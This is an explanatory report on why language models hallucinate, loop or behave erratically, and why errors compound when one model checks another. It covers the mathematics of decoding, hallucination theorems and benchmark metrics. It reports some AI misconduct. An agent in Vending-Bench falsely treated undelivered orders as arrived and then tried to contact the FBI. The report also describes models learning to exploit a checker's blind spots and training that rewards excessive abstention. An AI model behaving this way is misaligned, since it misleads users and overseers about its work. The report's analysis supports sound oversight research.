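# Hallucination, repetition and erratic behaviour in language models, and why the errors compound when models check other models

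## How a language model produces text, and what it means for another model to check it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which are systems in which a model plans, uses software tools and acts on the results with little human help. The output is fluent and often correct, but some of it is false. Sometimes a model gets stuck repeating a single sentence, and occasionally an agent abandons its task and does something else. Models produce far more output than people can read, so many developers and users have another language model check it. The usefulness of that check depends on how both models work.

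### From scores to text

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. A further step picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The calculation then repeats with the longer text.

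Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service agent has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask for clarification) and −1.0 (deny the request). The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model can change. The same four scores give these probabilities:

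| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. If the software then samples, drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, the customer gets a refusal about once in fifty tries at temperature 1 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token. It is repeatable under fixed conditions but tends to produce repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) proposed a common compromise, nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens and samples from the rest.

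A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty tokens. Nobody can review every possible output in advance, so a checker has to examine the text after the model writes it.

In a single call, a model works from its context, which consists of the instructions, any documents, the conversation, and the text it has generated so far. The context window is the maximum size of the context. In long agent runs, the history outgrows the window, and the older part is lost unless the software has saved it somewhere. As the model generates text, its own output becomes its input. The context doesn't record whether a token had a probability of 0.87 or 0.02 when the model generated it. If the second sentence of an answer contains a wrong date, the model generates the third sentence from text that includes that date.

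### Pretraining and post-training

The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that its predictions come closer to the token that actually follows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text are not labelled true or false, so the model gets examples of fluent language with none marked as wrong.

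Post-training then changes the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. Developers may train the model further on selected examples, including the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences, from automatic tests when a task has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics and programming, or from another language model. When another model provides the scores, its checking becomes part of the training process.

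Reinforcement learning has also helped produce reasoning systems, which generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These systems do much better on hard problems, but according to the same report, models still generate false statements, and their chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive.

### How the output goes wrong

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Invented legal citations are the best-documented example. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such filings, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal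 citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template with a case that never happened. His explanation fits the mechanics described above.

In another case before the same federal court, a magistrate judge counted citations as "fabricated" only if they were completely made up, according to the opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings the brief had completely mischaracterised. Both would be hallucinations by the definition above, but a checker can find a made-up case by looking up its name, and has to read the judgment to find a false summary of a real one.

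A repetition loop is a stretch of output in which a model keeps repeating the same words or the same step of reasoning without moving on. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small open reasoning model a competition problem that involves pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words. With greedy decoding, the model first counted the possible pairings correctly. It then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair, and eventually wrote "the word is the pair sorted" over and over without stopping.

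Erratic behaviour is output that fits neither the task nor the model's usual conduct, and that is not a simple factual error or a loop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, so it had nothing to stock. It emailed executives about a "critical system failure", announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account. The same model had the best average result of all those tested, ahead of the one human who tried the task. The test dates from February 2025, and the episode is weak evidence of how often current models derail (*AutoVend* (2026) describes a later version of the test that lasts a full simulated year). But it does show how one category of error can lead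 to another, because it began with a false statement about a delivery that stayed in the agent's working history and shaped what it did next.

### What a checking model does

In this section, the author model is the model that wrote the output, and a checker is any model that examines it. A checker also works by next-token prediction. The author model's text goes into its context along with instructions, and it generates a verdict token by token. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic version of this check as a function of the item under evaluation and the material that comes with it. The checker can use only those and what it learned in training. If the deciding fact is elsewhere, such as in a file the author model claims to have changed, the checker can't verify it unless its designers have given it tools to look.

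A model that checks another model's output may act as a judge, which scores outputs or picks the better of two, or as a critic, which lists faults. Developers use judges in benchmarks, the standard tests that compare models. The same model often fills both roles. For example, *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes judge models that return a score along with a written analysis of the reasons.

In a chain of agents, a reviewer approves the work or sends it back. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain in which the first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second computes changes and ratios, the third writes the report and the last reviews it. The reviewer has no access to the filings, so it can only check whether the report is internally consistent. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second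 calculates an 8.3% yearly increase from the wrong figure, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves a "well-structured analysis".

Finally, a checker can supply the rewards in post-training, in which case it is called a reward model. One model may do more than one of these jobs. *CompassVerifier* (2025), for example, presents a single model for both grading benchmarks and producing training rewards, in each case by comparing an answer with a known correct one. If such a model wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training against it would make those answers more common, and a benchmark graded by the same model would count the change as an improvement.

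The reasons for using models in these jobs are mostly practical. Human judgement remains the reference standard, but You and colleagues describe manual assessment as slow and costly, with assessors who disagree among themselves, and these problems get worse when evaluation has to run continuously during training. A model can apply the same instructions to any number of outputs at machine speed, and on many open-ended tasks its verdicts come close to human ones. There is also a reason that more money would not remove. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, observe that as models become more capable their mistakes get harder for people to find, which makes it tempting to defer to other models just where few humans could tell whether the deference is justified. (The lawyers have no such excuse. Anyone with access to a legal database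 can find out whether a case exists.)

### The arithmetic of a check

An error gets through when the author model makes a mistake and the checker misses it. A checker's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Suppose the author model gets 10% of its answers wrong and the checker's miss rate is also 10%. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The checker catches 90 of those and misses 10, so errors get through in 1% of all answers. A second checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%, provided its misses were independent of the first checker's.

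The checker also flags some correct outputs as wrong, and the share of correct outputs it flags is its false alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, it flags 45 of the 900 correct answers in addition to the 90 wrong ones, so a third of its flags are mistaken. Flagging an error also does not fix it. The Straits Times reports on a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotes in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotes that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

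Multiplying 10% by 10% is safe only if the miss rate applies to this author model's errors. If the miss rate comes from a test on other material, the calculation assumes independence, meaning that items the author model gets wrong are no harder than usual for the checker. The trademark brief gives some idea of how wrong that assumption can be. The lawyer said it went through three rounds of AI review. If each round had independently missed as many as half of the invented cases, one in eight would have survived, and the draft would have needed about 112 invented cases for 14 to remain. It cited only 60 cases in all. The rounds may have missed nearly all the invented cases, or kept missing the same ones. It is also possible that nobody asked for the citations to be checked, or that the review itself added some of the invented cases.

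One brief proves little, and court records in general are a poor guide to how often models miss fabrications when checking text. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) reports 1,870 cases in the database of AI fabrications by 11 August 2026, but the database excludes briefs whose fabrications a model caught in time, so the total doesn't give a miss rate.

The independent estimate can fail because the two models share errors, so the checker tends to pass the mistakes that the author model tends to make. It can also fail because an error changes form as one agent passes it to the next, as happened with Boeing's costs, and becomes something the checker cannot test. A third cause is training on the checker's verdicts, which teaches the author model to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. In each case the errors compound, meaning that they survive checking, spread or grow more than they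 would if each model erred independently.

Whether this happens in a given case has to be measured. If the author model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker missed 10% of errors in a test on other models' output, the checker could still miss anywhere from none to all of this author's errors. Wrong answers that reach the user could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the author's output, and the two published figures cannot narrow that range. Measuring the checker's actual miss rate means sampling the author model's own outputs, establishing the correct answers (the ground truth) without relying on either model, and counting the errors the checker misses when it sees only what it will see in actual use.

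## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Each time, the model could have abstained by declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

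The example comes from OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining produces such guesses even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training leaves many of them in place because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing.

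### Generating a true statement and recognising one

The argument about pretraining is a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. In this case, generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying a statement as valid or not.

Suppose a finite set of plausible statements is divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and that the training text contains only valid statements. (Real text also contains mistakes, which should only make errors more likely.) A pretrained model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

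Any such model can double as a classifier. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Label an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it "error" otherwise. If m is the share of items that get the wrong label, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

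The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. An error that the model rates above the threshold appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability at least 1/|E|. The other kind of misclassification is a valid statement rated below the threshold. Suppose the model gives the below-threshold statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones can account for only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest falls on errors.

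The term δ measures how far that supposition is off. It is a weak test of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the above-threshold statements too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

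Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of n people, none of which it has seen before, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. There are n true statements and 364n false ones. Every statement gets a probability of 1/(365n), just under the threshold of 1/(364n), so the classifier labels them all "error". It is right about every false statement and wrong about every true one, so m is one half. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so m is close to zero and the bound sets almost no minimum on the error rate.

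Under the theorem, models err at least twice as often when they generate statements as when they judge whether statements are valid, which is also a checker's job. This doesn't mean that a checker will catch most mistakes, because the theorem's test uses random errors, whereas a real checker sees the errors to which the author model assigned the highest probability. In the birthday case, the classifier does no better than chance, and a second model whose training text lacks the same birthdays has no information to check them against.

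### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues quantify this with the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. If eight out of ten training sentences about birthdays give Einstein's and the other two each give a different obscure person's, the singleton rate is 20%. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions after pretraining.

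The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. By his estimate, the chance that a bird-watcher's next bird is a new species is the share of sightings so far that were of species seen only once. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many facts never appeared at all. The model could memorise every one of these singletons and still err at about that rate, because the errors come from the missing facts.

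The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

K is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. The first correction is only half a percentage point for birthdays. The second is almost 12 points for a million examples and about 1.5 points for a hundred million. With a million examples, the two corrections together would reduce a 20% bound to less than 8%, so the simple rule "20% singletons, 20% hallucinations" needs a very large training set.

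The argument also assumes that the training answers are all true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. OpenAI's researchers expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. Their case is helped by the further assumption that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so that nothing else the model has learned offers a clue. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of the language in which a novelist wrote, which a model could often infer from the novelist's name. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments published by Miao and Kearns in 2026 largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

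The singleton argument doesn't explain invented references well. Publications are mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made them up. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate, but something else must be causing the errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The same may well be true of the invented court cases described earlier, since lawyers and judges cite real decisions repeatedly.

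Some errors come from what statisticians would call a poor model, and a better model can fix them. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and counts reliably. Reasoning would not help a model work out a birthday that nobody has published.

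### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. But developers compare models using benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models as graders, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" can score lower than an answer with factual errors.

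Two OpenAI models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

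The proposed remedy is a confidence target, which the question itself states. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper has a misprint here and gives 2.) At a confidence of 0.6, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. At 0.9 it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading the same two answers would be worth 0.6 and 0.9, and guessing pays both times.

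Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have them. The researchers also want to tell the model what the penalty is, which they call an open rubric, and to do so in the mainstream benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty the grader chose.

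In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. This is a small checking system, and the published scores make it possible to work out what it caught when the questions did not mention any penalty:

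| Model | Correct answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check | Share of wrong answers that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about a third |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about a third |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about two thirds |

The figures for wrong answers may be off by a point because they come from subtracting rounded scores, and another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because asking twice catches guesses that vary, like the three birthdays, but misses a wrong answer that the model gives both times. Claude Opus 4.5 had already abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, which may have removed many of the varying guesses and left the repeated errors.

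All four models scored worse with the check when graded on accuracy alone. With an open rubric, all four scored better with it at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers. Whether a developer adopts a check that removes most of the errors can therefore depend on which score they use.

The experiment also suggests that grading is only part of the problem. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Telling a model the penalty doesn't help much if it overestimates its chance of being right. The evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination is also indirect, because the argument shows that developers who select for accuracy will tend to select models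 that guess, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from that selection. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer can also build the penalty into training. The reinforcement learning described earlier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing for the same reason that benchmarks do. Several projects have tried a three-way reward, in which abstaining scores between a right answer and a wrong one. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes one such method, reports that an earlier three-way reward by Wei and colleagues reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the abstention reward across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards substantially reduced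 wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

If the reward for abstaining is too generous, a model can score best by never answering. Suppose a model can answer 20% of the questions but cannot tell which ones. Its confidence is 0.2 on every question, so for any confidence target above 0.2, its best policy is to abstain every time.

*KARL* (2026) describes how training can get stuck there. In a pilot study with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the training method generated a group of answers to each question and learned from the differences between their scores. Early on, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions scored higher, so training made them more common. Once every answer in a group was an abstention, all the scores were equal and the model had nothing to learn from, even on questions it might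 have learned to answer correctly. *KARL* calls this an irreversible "abstention trap". Other work on the problem includes *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which proposes a repair for training with error penalties.

All of this also depends on the grader, because a confident wrong guess earns the full reward if the grader accepts it. But even with a perfect grader, training can teach a model when to abstain only if something inside the model differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't.

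### Known and unknown names

There is evidence that models have such a signal, at least for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

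The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look inside the models. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

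The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused to answer almost every time when they increased the "unknown" feature, and refusals dropped sharply when they removed its ability to represent that feature. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when they increased the "known" feature. They also increased random features for comparison. The "unknown" feature made the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name.

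The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any post-training, and their features still controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have linked refusal to a signal the base model already had. The effects also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were weaker there and in the larger Gemma model. All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a related mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model has "default" circuits that make it decline to answer questions. If recognising a name switches these circuits off, a half-familiar name may be enough to stop the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants, so the model gives a fluent guess. That would help explain why hallucinations so often concern real people and institutions. Researchers are still studying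 the mechanism, for instance in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which examines why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of uncertainty about the answer itself. Using questions that a chat model had answered instead of refusing, they searched for a feature whose value, just before the answer began, differed between correct and wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random, the best feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer could use it to flag doubtful answers, but would still miss many errors. The models were also poor at reporting what they could recognise. When the researchers asked whether the model was sure it knew a name, it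 leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. They prove different things, and none shows that a model must state a falsehood when it could say "I don't know".

The singleton theorem builds on an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which doesn't include prompts or abstentions. The earlier result also defines a fact oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a statement counts as a fact if the distribution of training documents can produce it, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it might generate a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, such as someone's correct but unlisted birthday.

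*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a ground-truth function that maps each question to its correct answer. It uses the theory of computation to prove that no model can match every such function. Proofs of this kind number all possible models, then define a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on question one, from the second model's answer on question two, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

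*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this to mean that a model can't fully correct itself and will always need outside help, such as document search or a person. By the same logic, a second language model can't be a perfect checker either. But the proof only guarantees a mistake on some question, perhaps one that nobody would ever ask. It doesn't show how often either model would fail, so hallucination rates have to be measured. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title.

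OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain. A program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, its abstentions would still be failures, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer. This report uses "hallucination" to mean a false statement presented as fact, and in that sense OpenAI is right that it is avoidable.

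The reply is consistent with OpenAI's own theorem because the theorem's bound depends on δ. A model that always abstains puts all its probability on sentences that make up little of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero. A model that never errs must therefore be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Pretraining works against this miscalibration, but post-training can cause it. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem's kind of calibration concerns how closely the model's output resembles its training text, so a model can lose it and still estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

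However, abstaining makes a model less useful, and the database program can't do most of what people want from a language model. OpenAI's researchers review other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. The developer of an actual product therefore has to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid a wrong one, which is what a confidence target specifies.

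The theory is also less useful for errors that don't come from a lack of knowledge. The general inequality covers any kind of mistake, but it yields a number only when someone can say how hard the matching classification problem is, as with birthdays. Nobody has a singleton rate for misreading a document. The agent that misstated Boeing's costs had the correct figure in its context, so abstaining would also have been wrong. Long answers are a poor fit too, because the theorem counts a biography with one false date and a biography that is false throughout as one error each.

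Search engines and document retrieval can supply a missing fact, but they don't fix reasoning errors such as miscounting letters. A confidence target doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, as it may be if its training text repeats a popular misconception. A checker can look for such errors by comparing a summary with its source document, if it has the document, or by redoing a calculation, if it is better at the calculation than the model that wrote the answer.

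## How to measure how often a model hallucinates

Published hallucination rates for well-known models run from a few per cent to more than half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which uses conversations with follow-up questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases when it had no web search. Both figures can be correct, because the tests differ in the models, the questions, the help available to the models and how the rate was calculated.

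### What to divide by

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 45 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on the other 53. Model B gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and abstains on the other 4.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 45% | 60% |
| Wrong share of all questions | 2% | 36% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 2/47 = 4.3% | 36/96 = 37.5% |
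| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | 2/55 = 3.6% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Right minus wrong | 43 | 24 |

Model B wins on accuracy and loses on everything else. Its "hallucination rate" could be 36%, 37.5% or 90%, depending on who reports it.

Someone setting up a checker needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, leaving out abstentions, because those answers are what the checker will receive. Another measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right one, but not how often it fails. A model that gives 99 right answers and one wrong one scores 100% on this measure, while a model that always abstains scores 0%.

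When the score is right answers minus wrong answers, one error cancels one correct answer, which is the penalty that matches a confidence target of 50%. A hospital might want a target of 75%, at which each error subtracts three points. Model A would then score 39 and model B −48.

The choice matters for real models too. In the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 without the double check gave wrong answers to 30% of all questions, 45% of those it answered, and 48% of those it either got wrong or left unanswered.

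### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The researchers' employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026.

The benchmark's hallucination rate uses the narrow definition. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). The benchmark also has a net score, right minus wrong, which runs from −100 to 100.

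Three different models lead on the three measures. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. The published scores are enough to work out approximately how two of these models answered:

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) |
|---|---|---|
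| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partial answer or abstention | 36 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate as the benchmark defines it | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong share of answers that were right or wrong | about 7% | about 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions correctly and guesses on most of the rest. Its hallucination rate of 69% is correct by the benchmark's definition, but many readers would take it to mean that two out of three answers are false. Argon's 4% could also be misread. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

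The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy next to it. In an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%.

Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The leaders now score far above zero, even though version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A lower score on version 1.1 than on the original version therefore doesn't mean that a model got worse.

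Another weakness of a published benchmark is that developers may train on its questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on the public and private sets. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done noticeably better on them.

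### Web search, follow-up questions and long answers

AA-Omniscience tests the knowledge a model has stored from training. Artificial Analysis argues that this knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. In its example, a model asked about "MCP" might search for "Multi Client Persistence" if it hasn't learned that the term refers to Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

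HalluHard is closer to how people use chatbots. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues included follow-up questions because they found that hallucination gets worse as the conversation grows and early errors lead to others.

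According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2%. These models are now several releases old, so the rates should not be read as current. The comparison of Opus 4.5 with and without search is more durable evidence, since search roughly halved the rate but still left many errors. A model with search can misread a page or cite one that doesn't support the claim.

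A model's hallucination rate depends on whether you count false claims or answers that contain at least one, and the gap widens as answers get longer. If 5% of a model's claims are false, independently of each other, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The definition of failure matters at least as much. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. A larger project by 22 public broadcasters found that four AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news,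 major study reveals* (2025). Misrepresentation is broader than factual error, so that figure isn't comparable to a score on AA-Omniscience.

### Asking the same questions every day

A benchmark that asks each question once can miss an error that comes and goes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July 2026. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in twenty, at random, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, and seventy daily tests have a 97% chance of catching it at least once.

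Full Fact's staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the main misinformation about the most sensitive topics. But some presented old information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, describes several of the errors. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

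On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 arrivals up to and including 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the answer still includes the arrivals on 1 August, so a checker that only repeated the subtraction would have missed the error.

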